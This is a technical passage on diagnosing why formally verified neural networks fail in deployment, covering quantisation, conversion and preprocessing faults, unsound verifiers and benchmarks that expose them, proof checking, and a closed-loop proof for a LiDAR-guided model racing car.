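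Giacobbe and colleagues built a verifier that reproduces the integer arithmetic of quantised networks exactly, and applied it to an 890-neuron MNIST classifier quantised to between 6 and 10 bits. They compared its answers with those of Reluplex, a verifier that treats the network as a function on real numbers. Reluplex often gave wrong answers about the quantised versions, and did so more often with fewer bits. In a second network, which predicts students' mathematics grades, the largest gap in predicted grades between two students who differed only in gender grew as the number of bits fell.

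The exact method was slow, taking a median of 3 hours 41 minutes to find an attack on the MNIST classifier. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) made this approach several orders of magnitude faster. It also proved that if properties can refer to individual bits, verification is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than NP-complete problems. But most properties are simple inequalities between numbers, and for those, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the problem stays in NP, as it does for real arithmetic. Theoretical difficulty is therefore no reason to verify the original network instead of the quantised one.

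In integer arithmetic, the order of addition also doesn't affect the sum, as long as no total is too big to store. Jia and Rinard suggest using coarse steps to remove rounding errors from other implementations too. If the exact result is always a multiple of 0.01 and every implementation comes within 0.004 of it, rounding to the nearest 0.01 gives the correct answer everywhere.

Proofs about quantised arithmetic don't automatically apply to floating point either. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes PANDA, a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show, without revealing the underlying data, that a quantised version of CROWN's calculation succeeded. This doesn't guarantee that CROWN would give the same result in real or floating-point arithmetic, although the bounds differed by less than 10% in tests. Even a conclusion about the quantised network needs a further argument about numerical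 errors, which the developers have not yet supplied.

### Conversion and preprocessing faults

Engineers often train a network in one framework and convert it to run in another. A conversion fault can be far larger than any rounding error and still go unnoticed. For example, many networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts a stored mean from each value and divides the result by √(v + c), where v is a stored variance and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The default value of c is 0.00001 in the PyTorch framework and 0.001 in the Keras framework.

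If a converter loses the original setting and the new framework uses its own default, a unit with a variance of 1 changes by only about 0.05%, but a unit with a variance of 0.001 shrinks by 29%. If only a few units have such low variances, overall accuracy may hardly change, so the network would pass a routine test. Other faults, such as reading the rows of a weight matrix as columns, usually ruin the network's accuracy, so they are easy to spot.

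The network that ran can differ from the one that was verified even when the file hashes match, because the runtime may merge layers or reduce the precision when it loads the file. Exchange formats such as ONNX leave out many of these details.

Preprocessing faults are harder to find by replaying the network. Suppose an update to a car's camera software swaps red and blue. The border of a speed-limit sign turns blue, but every pixel value stays within the valid range of 0 to 1. If the investigator runs the deployed and verified networks on the saved network input, their outputs agree because that input already has the colours swapped. The comparison therefore has to start from the raw image, with each network using its own preprocessing.

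Even a preprocessing change that looks harmless can take an image outside the region a proof covers. Two programs may both shrink a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels but average neighbouring pixels differently. If the proof covers changes of up to 2/255 per pixel around one version of the image, the other version may differ by more than that. The answer to question 1 would then be "no", and an investigator might wrongly blame the camera.

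### Finding the first layer that differs

The way to locate a difference is to run both versions on the failing input and compare their intermediate values. For the heater with the old file, the reading of 0.5 gives:

| Value | Verified network | Deployed network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second unit | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Output | 1 | 1.8 |

The inputs and the first unit agree, but the second unit differs by 0.8. Single-precision rounding could explain less than a millionth of that difference, so the next thing to check is the constant in the second unit, which is 1.8 instead of 1.

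In a larger network, almost every value differs slightly, so the investigator needs an estimate of how much difference to expect. If a unit adds n products in single precision, and both versions received the same input, its rounding error is at most about

n × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

For 784 inputs and an absolute sum of 10, the bound on the rounding error is about 0.0005, though the actual error is usually much smaller. The reference should run in double precision so that its own rounding is negligible. The investigator should also allow for the difference that each layer inherits from the one before.

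Suppose a comparison gives these illustrative results:

| Compared at | Largest difference | Most that rounding could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessed input | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.0000004 | 0.00005 |
| Layer 2 | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| Layer 3 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Layer 4 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Final scores | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The investigation should start at layer 3, where the difference first exceeds the limit. The later differences are larger, but they may result from it. To test layer 3 on its own, the investigator gives both copies of it the same input, taken from the verified network's layer 2. If the outputs still differ by about 0.04, the two copies compute different things, and comparing their weights and settings should show why.

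Testing each layer separately like this also helps in deep networks. The worst-case limit on rounding error grows with every layer, and after ten layers it may be so large that the error from a real fault falls within it. If both copies of a layer start from the same input, the limit covers only the rounding in that layer.

It also helps to run the same comparison on a hundred or so inputs that didn't fail. The pattern of differences often suggests the cause:

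| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The inputs to layer 1 already differ | Preprocessing |
| The values agree until one layer, then jump on most inputs | A conversion fault or wrong weights |
| Every layer adds a difference far above single-precision rounding | Reduced precision |
| Every layer stays within the rounding limit, but the decision changes | Rounding near a decision boundary |

For the last pattern, the investigator should check the verified network's margin on the failing input. If the margin is 0.5 and rounding can shift it by only 0.001, rounding didn't change the decision, so the comparison is incomplete.

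The difference between the two versions can jump suddenly even at a layer that is working correctly. ReLU never makes the difference between two values larger, but a step function can. The binarised traffic-sign networks, for example, use one to reduce each intermediate value to −1 or 1. If one version computes −0.0000001 before the step and the other computes 0.0000001, the values afterwards differ by 2. The investigator should therefore compare the values just before each step as well as after it.

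Measuring intermediate values can also change the result. Many runtimes merge neighbouring layers for speed, and requesting the values between those layers can prevent the merge, which changes the rounding. After adding the extra outputs, the investigator should confirm that the deployed network still gives the original wrong answer. If it doesn't, the merging may have caused the failure, and the comparison should use only the values available while the layers remain merged.

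## When the verifier is wrong

In the fourth heater case, the verified file itself breaks the limit that a verifier certified for N + S, so the certificate is false. Replacing the file, processor or sensor won't help. The investigator has to find the fault in the verifier, because it may have produced other false certificates.

### Wrong mathematics and wrong code

A verifier can issue a false certificate because its abstraction isn't conservative, in which case even a perfect implementation would give wrong answers. Alternatively, the mathematics may be right and the code wrong. A network with a single unit can illustrate both:

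M(x) = 1 − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1]

As x rises from 0 to 1, M falls from 1 to 0, so its lowest value is 0. To bound M from below, a verifier needs a line that never falls below ReLU. For inputs between l and u, the correct line is u(x − l)/(u − l), which here is (x + 1)/2. M is therefore at least 1 − (x + 1)/2, which is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 0. The verifier thus correctly proves that M is at least 0.

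Suppose the verifier uses the line x/2 instead. The same calculation gives 1 − x/2, which is never below 0.5 on this range, so the verifier wrongly certifies that M is at least 0.5, even though M(1) is 0.

A programmer could arrive at x/2 by leaving "− l" out of the formula. This is a software bug if the published formula is correct, and a mathematical error if the published formula has the same omission. The investigator can tell which by calculating the line by hand from the published formula and comparing it with the line in the program. A mathematical error casts doubt on every tool that uses the method, whereas a bug affects certain versions of one program, often only for networks with a particular type of layer.

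The wrong line is exact at x = 0, where both x/2 and ReLU(x) are 0, so a developer who tested the bounds only at the centre of the precondition would miss the error.

Some tools use methods that aren't conservative, and their developers say so. SobolBox can infer "unsat" verdicts from samples, and its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound" in the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Before looking for a bug, the investigator should check which method produced the verdict, because the verdict may never have been a proof.

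### The containment check

If an abstraction is conservative, its bounds contain every value that the network can produce from an input in the precondition. The investigator can therefore run the network on the counterexample, record the value at each layer, and look for the first one outside the verifier's bounds. For M with the wrong line, the counterexample x = 1 gives:

| Value | Network at x = 1 | Verifier's bound at x = 1 | Inside? |
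|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | Between −1 and 1 | Yes |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | At most x/2 = 0.5 | No |
| Output | 0 | At least 1 − x/2 = 0.5 | No |

The search should start with the code or formula for ReLU, since the error in the output follows from it.

The check has to include the lines as well as any constant ranges, because many verifiers calculate both, and this unit's constant range, [0, 1], is correct even when the line is wrong.

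If the verifier split the precondition, each piece has its own bounds, and the counterexample only has to satisfy the bounds for the piece that contains it. That piece may be missing. For example, suppose the verifier splits [−1, 1] at 0 and then drops the right half. On [−1, 0], M is always 1, so the verifier "proves" that M is at least 0.5 on all of [−1, 1] without computing any wrong bounds.

The result of the check suggests where to look:

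| Finding | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|
| The verifier's own copy of the network gives different values from the reference execution | The code that reads the network file |
| A value lies outside its bounds | The bound calculation for that layer |
| No piece contains the counterexample | The code that splits the precondition |
| Every value lies inside its bounds | The code that reads the property or combines the results |

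In the last case, the output bounds contain an output that violates the postcondition. Such bounds can't support a proof, so the error must come from a later step or from a misreading of the postcondition.

The first value outside its bounds isn't always in the faulty layer. Suppose the upper bound in layer 2 should be 5 but is 3, and the counterexample produces 2.9 there. That value passes the check, so a violation may not appear until layer 4. Checking other inputs that satisfy the precondition can help, because any input that produces more than 3 in layer 2 exposes the fault.

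The check can also find faults before they cause a false certificate. The faulty verifier would have correctly reported that M is at least −1, but running the check on any input other than 0 would have revealed the bad line. According to Ladner and colleagues, the ACT verifier automates this check by comparing sampled runs of the network with its own bounds to detect unsoundness. However, samples can miss a bound that fails on very few inputs, such as the interval one millionth wide where N + S breaks its limit. An input from a real failure is a better test because the investigator already knows that the verifier got something wrong about it.

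Some verifiers pass part of the problem to a general optimisation solver, such as Gurobi, and get back only the answer that no solution exists. There may be no bounds to inspect, but the investigator can substitute the counterexample's values into the constraints the verifier sent. For M, these values are x = 1 and y = 1, where y stands for ReLU(x). They satisfy the correct constraint, y ≤ (x + 1)/2, but not the wrong one, y ≤ x/2. If the values break a constraint, the verifier wrote that constraint incorrectly. If they satisfy every constraint by more than the solver's numerical tolerance, either the solver gave a wrong answer or the verifier misread it.

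### Planted counterexamples

All of these checks start from a suspicion that something is wrong, and for hard properties there may be no reason to suspect anything. In VNN-COMP 2023, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a set of properties of vision transformers, and no competitor found a counterexample to any of them. Another verifier, Marabou, reported proving all of them. Zhou and colleagues recount that this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with Marabou's use of an external solver.

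SoundnessBench addresses this by planting counterexamples in advance. Zhou and colleagues built 26 small networks of nine designs, with 10, 25 or 75 inputs and two classes. For each network, they chose ten random points and picked a counterexample near the edge of the permitted region around each. They then trained the network to misclassify these counterexamples but classify everything else in those regions correctly.

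These aims conflict, and the counterexamples also had to stay hidden, because most verifiers search for counterexamples before attempting a proof. Two techniques helped. The training objective required the wrong class to win by only a small margin, since a large margin would make the counterexample easier to find. Training also reused attacks from the previous 300 rounds instead of only the latest. In a comparison on four networks, no counterexamples stayed hidden when training used only the latest attacks.

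The researchers then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second suite of attacks. These attacks still missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks the researchers examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

They tested four verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. False certificates appeared on five of the 26 networks:

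| Network | Hidden counterexamples | Verifier | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | 1 each |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | α,β-CROWN | 9 when splitting on units, 6 when splitting on inputs |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | NeuralSAT | 9 when splitting on units, 3 when splitting on inputs |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | Marabou, 2023 version | 10 |
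| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | Marabou, 2023 version | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | Marabou, 2023 version | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they calculated their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so that successive windows never overlap. That is a common design, but these networks didn't follow it, and the library silently returned wrong bounds instead of stopping with an error. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug. This was a mistake in the code, since the mathematics of averaging is not in doubt.

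The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect a fault in how it interacts with Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems. The 2024 version of Marabou gave no false certificates, but it doesn't support vision transformers, so it couldn't be run on two of the three networks on which the 2023 version failed. PyRAT also gave no false certificates, but it doesn't support vision transformers either.

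The networks also came with properties that had no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of all 20 such properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. A tool that proves everything where its strongest competitors prove almost nothing may have a better method, but its proofs need a containment check before anyone relies on them. ACT's 200 proofs out of 200 on the transformer benchmark in 2026 are such a case.

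Passing SoundnessBench is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues tested this by deliberately introducing faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When they made the verifiers discard random subproblems, the benchmark exposed the fault only once the verifiers were discarding 38% to 45% of the new subproblems in each round. When they made the bounds too narrow, it exposed the fault only once they had cut the bounds by 26% to 50%, depending on the network. A verifier with bounds 10% too narrow would have passed on those networks. One likely reason is that the bounds started out loose, so narrowing them a little still left room for the counterexample.

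VNN-COMP adopted a version of the benchmark without one of its safeguards. Kaulen and colleagues state in the 2025 report that every instance in this version has a counterexample. Developers who know this could avoid all penalties on the benchmark by making their tool never claim a proof there, even if it issues many false certificates elsewhere.

### Problems with known answers

Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach and built properties that are true by construction. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, does this in nine ways. One computes the exact distance r at which a small ReLU network first changes its answer, so a certified radius is correct slightly below r and incorrect slightly above it.

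They ran five verifiers on 225 properties that they had constructed to be true:

| Verifier | Proved | Wrongly reported as violated | No answer within the limit | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The researchers attribute many of the eight errors to numerical tolerances. If a network changes its answer at a distance of 0.1, a radius of 0.0999 leaves a gap of only 0.0001. A tool that tolerates an error of that size can report a counterexample that lies just outside the precondition. These errors are easy to catch because anyone can test the reported input.

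The answers are slightly less certain than "by construction" suggests. For the 22 properties of polynomial networks, the researchers searched numerically for counterexamples from 50 random starting points, which could miss one. For the properties near the exact distance r, the answer depends on an optimisation program that also has finite precision.

A separate test used radii slightly above r, where the properties are false, and found a more serious fault. A popular verifier, which the researchers don't name, was issuing false certificates. Suppose a network should always choose class 0 over classes 1, 2 and 3. The verifier checked the three possible violations in turn, but its preliminary routine returned only the last result. If class 1 could beat class 0 and class 3 couldn't, the verifier reported that no counterexample existed.

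A containment check would miss this bug, because every bound was correct and the mistake was in how the program combined the results. A simple way to catch it is to give the verifier each possibility as a separate property. If it finds a counterexample for class 1 alone but reports none for "class 1, 2 or 3", the two results contradict each other. Reordering the possibilities would also have changed the verdict. The developers have since corrected the routine so that it reports a proof only after ruling out every possibility.

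VNN-COMP has its own benchmark with known answers, called SAT ReLU. It translates 100 random logical formulas into networks, each of which has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula. Half the formulas can be satisfied, so the benchmark contains both true and false properties, which makes it harder to game than one in which every property is false.

Verifiers for ordinary software do worse on neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs that range from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the correct answers because they had built the programs to have them or, for small problems, had tried every possible input. On average, the software verifiers gave correct verdicts on only 11% of the problems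 and wrong ones on 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time and didn't fully support C's standard mathematics library. Supplying the missing functions as explicit code made no visible difference. But most tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of the benchmark appeared, and the second version is now part of the annual competition for software verifiers.

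### Error counts in the competition

VNN-COMP publishes the number of incorrect results from each tool. The main-track totals below come from Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | Did not compete | Did not compete | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | Did not compete | Did not compete | 14 |
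| ACT | Did not compete | Did not compete | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These counts include invalid and missing counterexamples as well as false certificates. The counterexample problems probably explain most of Agate's total, since it received credit for 254 proofs in 2026 but for no counterexamples.

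The twelve tools other than Agate gave 24,126 correct results and 180 incorrect ones in 2026, an error rate of about 0.7%. The rate was about 0.03% for α,β-CROWN, but 3.4% for NeuralSAT and 4% for nnenum. In the earlier worked example, the verifier's software had a 2% chance of being at fault. Someone investigating a real conflict should adjust that figure for the tool and version that produced the proof.

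NeuralSAT came fourth in the competition despite making 94 errors. Before the organisers rescale the scores for each benchmark, the penalty for that many errors equals the points awarded for 1,410 correct answers.

The totals almost certainly undercount false proofs, because a false proof counts as correct unless a tool finds a counterexample. Undercounting is most likely for the hardest properties, where a proof is also most impressive.

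The same caution applies to tools with a clean record. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in 2026 with 3,108 correct results and no recorded errors, but that doesn't establish that all 1,947 of its proofs are valid.

### A second verifier

The easiest defence is to check the same property with another verifier. If the second tool finds a counterexample and the reference execution confirms it, the first tool's proof is invalid. If the second tool also reports a proof, confidence should rise, but how much depends on what the two tools share.

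Suppose each of two verifiers has a 2% chance of wrongly certifying a particular false property. If their errors are independent, there is a 0.04% chance that both do. But if half of each tool's risk comes from a library they share, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high. For example, because of the average-pooling bug, an engineer who checked α,β-CROWN's proof with NeuralSAT would have received the same false answer.

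It is therefore better to pair α,β-CROWN with a tool that calculates its bounds differently than with one that ranks highly. In 2026, SuperSimple used auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does, and several of the leading tools could call Gurobi. PyRAT and CORA are better choices because they mainly use zonotopes, which are shapes that record how values in the network depend on each other. PyRAT's developers also say that its bounds account for rounding on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs.

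Even with two unrelated tools, the engineer has to trust that the property file is correct and that both tools read the network as intended. If the second tool times out, that is little evidence for or against the first tool's proof. This is a serious limitation because the properties that only one tool can prove are the ones that most need checking.

### Shrinking the network

When a verifier gives a false certificate for a network with thousands of units, the fault may involve only a few of them. In 2023, Elsaleh and Katz released DelBugV, a tool that shrinks such a network to the smallest structure that still triggers the error. This is similar to shrinking a failing input, except that the tool shrinks the network.

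An investigator can apply the same idea by hand. After each removal of a layer or some units, the investigator checks that the verifier still reports a proof and that the smaller network still has a counterexample. If either check fails, the investigator restores what was removed and tries something else. The second check is needed because removing a unit changes the function the network computes, so the proof might be valid for the smaller network.

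With luck, the result is a network as small as M, where the developer can check every bound by hand. A small case also helps to distinguish an error in the mathematics from a bug in the code, because the developer can work through the published method in a few lines.

Zhou and colleagues point out that DelBugV is useful only once someone has a case that triggers the error. It helps repair a verifier after a false certificate has been found, but it gives no reason to trust the next certificate. The smallest case may also expose only one of several bugs, so the repaired verifier should be run again on the original network.

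### Proofs for a separate checker

A counterexample is easy to check, but most verifiers provide no easily checked evidence when they report a proof. In 2022, Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz published a method that makes a verifier write out each proof so that a separate program can check it.

For a ReLU network, such a proof can consist of inequalities and numbers to multiply them by. Take the true property that M is at least 0, and again let y stand for ReLU(x). A counterexample would need y to be greater than 1. The verifier supplies two inequalities and a multiplier for each:

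1 × (y ≤ x/2 + 1/2)

1/2 × (x ≤ 1)

Adding the inequalities gives y + x/2 ≤ x/2 + 1, so y is at most 1 and there is no counterexample. Finding the right multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. So the checker can be much shorter than the verifier, and people can inspect it more thoroughly.

The false proof that M is at least 0.5 has the same form. A counterexample would need y to be greater than 0.5, and the faulty verifier supplies 1 × (y ≤ x/2) and 1/2 × (x ≤ 1), which add up to y ≤ 1/2. The arithmetic is correct, so a checker that accepted y ≤ x/2 without checking it would approve the proof. A useful checker must itself derive the line for ReLU from the limits on x, and reject x/2 because it doesn't match. In a deep network, the limits on each unit come from earlier calculations, so those need proofs too.

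A checker can also catch faults unrelated to bounds. If it confirms that the pieces cover the whole precondition, it will detect the missing right half of [−1, 1]. If it requires a separate proof for each way of violating the postcondition, it will reject the output of a verifier that returns only the last result.

The engineer still has to trust both the checker and the code that reads the two input files, and to assume that ideal arithmetic describes the network well enough. Proofs can also become very long, because each piece of the precondition needs a separate proof. Zhou and colleagues object that the 2022 method works with only one verifier, so it can't be used to test the others.

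Others have since extended this idea, with Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer publishing work on generating and checking proofs, and Elboher and colleagues on producing proofs when a verifier uses abstraction. The VNN-COMP reports for 2025 and 2026 describe compulsory proofs for "unsat" verdicts as a longer-term goal. For now, a tool can win the competition without supplying any.

### Machine-checked abstractions

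Instead of checking every proof, researchers can prove once that a rule for calculating bounds is always conservative. For the upper line of ReLU, with l below 0 and u above 0, the argument has two cases:

1. If x is at most 0, ReLU(x) is 0. The line u(x − l)/(u − l) is at least 0 because x is at least l.
2. If x is above 0, ReLU(x) is x. Subtracting x from the line leaves −l(u − x)/(u − l), which is at least 0 because l is negative and x is at most u.

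The line is therefore never below ReLU. The same argument fails for the wrong line, ux/(u − l), because subtracting x from it leaves lx/(u − l), which is negative for every positive x. A person can check this in a minute, but a modern verifier has rules for many functions and layer types, and some are far more complicated. A theorem prover can check all these rules and will detect an error such as the missing "− l".

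Proving a verifier's formulas correct rules out mathematical errors, but a programmer can still copy a formula into code incorrectly. To rule out coding errors too, developers have to prove the program itself correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier. The engineer still has to trust the theorem prover, the compiler and the specification.

Even a machine-checked rule might not have prevented the average-pooling bug. The library's calculation may well have been right for every layer whose window moves by its own width, and a theorem prover would have accepted it with that condition attached. The bug was that the program never checked whether the condition held.

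## When the environment breaks the proof's assumptions

If everyone agreed beforehand that the heater's readings would never go above 1, the reading of 1.8 points to a fault in the sensor or the room. An open-loop proof assumes that such readings don't occur. A closed-loop proof includes a model of the surroundings, so it can guarantee more, but the real environment can violate its assumptions in more ways.

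### How a closed-loop proof works

Besides the network N, the proof needs a set X₀ of starting states, a function g that gives the sensor readings in each state, and a function f that gives the next state from the current state and the network's output. The verifier computes a sequence of sets, X₁, X₂ and so on, with this rule:

Xₖ₊₁ contains f(x, N(g(x))) for every x in Xₖ

These are the reachable states. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe from every starting state in X₀ for as many steps as the verifier computed. In practice the verifier computes conservative sets, which can include states the system never reaches, and this excess tends to grow with the number of steps.

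If a heater starts at 0.5 or below and its reading can rise by at most 0.05 per step, the top of the reachable set is 0.55 after one step and 1 after ten. The proof stops at ten steps because an eleventh could take the reading outside the range for which N has a proof.

The proof's assumptions about the world are all in the set of initial states X₀, the dynamics f and the sensor model g. A mistake in g is easy to miss because the network acts on a wrong reading, and the resulting behaviour looks like bad control.

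### A proof about a racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural network controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car and then drove the car in a real corridor. The car navigates with LiDAR, which sends out laser beams and measures the distance to the first thing each one hits. A full scan has 1,081 beams, but most of the networks received measurements from only 21. Ten times a second, the network turns the latest scan into a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way.

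The researchers trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The program earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for crashing. It also lost a little for sharp steering on the straights, because smooth controllers are easier to verify. The property to be verified was that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run, which takes it around one corner.

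| Part of the proof | Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The car starts in a strip 20 cm wide in the middle of the hallway | Someone puts it down elsewhere |
| Motion | The tyres don't slip, and the car's top speed is about 2.4 metres per second | A dusty floor or a weak battery |
| Sensing | Each ray returns the distance to the first wall, or 5 metres if no wall is closer | A surface that deflects the beam |
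| Surroundings | The hallways are straight and empty, with 90-degree right turns | An open door |
| Timing | The network steers every 0.1 seconds | A busy processor |

The verifier, Verisig, could only handle the starting strip in slices at most half a centimetre wide, and each slice took more than an hour on average. Only about a tenth of that time was spent analysing the network. The sensor model was harder because when the car's position is uncertain, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities. Verisig finished the proof for seven of the twelve controllers with 21 rays, and for none with 61.

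### In the corridor

Ivanov and colleagues drove all twelve controllers, including the five without finished proofs, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the corridor left as it was. The controllers came from two training algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Adding up the published results gives these numbers of safe runs:

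| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |
| Seven with finished proofs | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five without finished proofs | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Six trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 (90%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Six trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 (92%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers still crashed in six of 70 runs, although their proofs ruled out any crash. The road test was also more lenient than the proved property, since a run counted as safe unless the car hit a wall. The researchers blame the crashes on sensor faults that the covers didn't eliminate.

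Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the corridor resembles the model, but the table supports a weaker claim. In the covered corridor, controllers without finished proofs did about as well as those with them. This shows that the model was roughly right there, but not that having a proof made a controller safer.

In the uncovered corridor, nearly all the extra crashes came from the DDPG controllers. Two of these had finished proofs, yet one had no safe runs out of ten and the other had two. The verifier had needed slices of 0.2 cm for both, while 0.5 cm was enough for the verified TD3 controllers. Ivanov and colleagues say that needing narrower slices may mean a network is more sensitive to its inputs. In these two cases, the difficulty of the proof was a better guide to the controller's safety than the fact that it had been proved safe,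 though two controllers from one algorithm are weak evidence.

### Tracing the crashes to missing rays

The scans recorded before the crashes contained several failed rays. When a shiny surface deflects a beam, nothing comes back to the sensor, so the scan shows open space where there is a wall.

Finding bad rays in a log doesn't prove that they caused the crash, because the same faults might also occur in safe runs. The researchers therefore went back to the simulation and removed five rays at random around the turn, imitating a scan that had led to a crash. They report the results for four controllers:

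| Controller | Safe in simulation with five rays missing | Safe in the uncovered corridor |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The percentages don't match exactly, but the controllers that did badly in the corridor also did badly in the simulation. Covering the surfaces removed most of the fault and most of the crashes. Together, these results are good evidence that the missing rays caused the crashes.

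The obvious remedy was to train a controller on scans with missing rays. Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce the faults but couldn't train a robust controller with the algorithms they used, and they left this as an open problem. They don't establish why training failed, but one plausible reason is that the network receives only one scan at a time, and a missing wall in that scan looks just like a real opening. A scan from a tenth of a second earlier could show that the wall was there, but a network without memory can't use it. Even if retraining had succeeded, the new network would have needed a new proof whose sensor model included the faults.

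### A sensor model learned from the same runs

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to include the faults in the model. They used 115 of the recorded runs, whose logs contained only LiDAR scans, so they first estimated the car's position at each moment. They then calculated the ideal scan for that position and marked every ray that differed from it by more than a threshold. They trained a second network to predict from the position and the ideal scan which rays would fail, and set those rays to the maximum range.

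A network that generated the faulty distances directly would have been less suitable because its output changes continuously with its input. It would produce every distance between "0.8 metres" and "no wall", so the verifier would have to check readings that never occur.

The researchers simulated the twelve controllers with this noise model and compared the results with the real runs in the uncovered corridor. With the version they later used for verification, the simulated share of safe runs was within 11 percentage points of the real share for eight controllers and off by 16, 26, 29 and 48 points for the other four. On average, the simulation somewhat overestimated safety, with 72% safe runs compared with 63% in reality.

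The simulation was furthest off for the second DDPG controller with 128 units per layer, which was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only 4 of 10 real ones. If its true rate were 88%, four or fewer safe runs out of ten would happen only about once in 2,500 sets of ten. This controller appears only in the appendix, not among the four compared in the main text. A more accurate noise model didn't help. The largest version predicted every scan in the training data correctly and still gave 88%. The simulated car may have visited positions for which there was little data, or the model of its motion may be wrong. For this controller, removing five rays at random had given a rate closer to the real one.

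Waite and colleagues had so few runs that they trained on all of them and kept none for testing. They argue that the comparison of crashes partly serves as a test, since the simulated car doesn't exactly follow the real car's path. They also describe all twelve controllers as previously verified, but Ivanov and colleagues report finished proofs for only seven.

They then completed a new proof for one TD3 controller that included the noise model and an extra network that cleans up each scan before the controller receives it. The proof took 8,236 slices at an average of about three hours each, or nearly three years of computing if run one after another. The original proof for this controller had taken 40 slices and about 90 hours, though on different machines. The researchers haven't reported driving the car with the extra network. The noise model also predicts the same faults every time the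 car is in the same place, so the proof covers one corridor with one pattern of reflections and might no longer apply if a new metal door changed that pattern.

A follow-up, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), replaces the prediction of particular faults with statistical limits on the perception error. It uses conformal prediction, which uses errors measured on sample data to calculate a limit that a new error will exceed only with a chosen small probability. The resulting guarantee is therefore only statistical. The limits are wider in states where the sensor is less accurate. In a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, these limits gave significantly smaller reachable sets than limits that depend only on time.

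### Finding the first step the model doesn't allow

The racing-car work suggests a general procedure for a failure under a closed-loop proof, once the investigator has confirmed that the network ran correctly.

1. Check that the logged starting state is in X₀.
2. Test the motion model. For each step, put the logged state and the logged steering into f, and compare the prediction with the next logged state. Start again from the log at every step, so that errors don't accumulate.
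3. Test the sensor model. For each step, put the logged state into g and compare the result with the logged readings, one ray at a time.
4. Find the first step at which either comparison fails.
5. Add that deviation, and nothing else, to the simulation and see whether the failure returns.

This invented log shows a car in the middle of a hallway 1.5 metres wide, with a ray that points 69 degrees to the left:

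| Time (s) | Distance moved: model / log (m) | Ray: model / log (m) | Steering on the logged scan | Steering on the ideal scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0° | 0° |
| 3.1 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 5.00 | 13° left | 0° |
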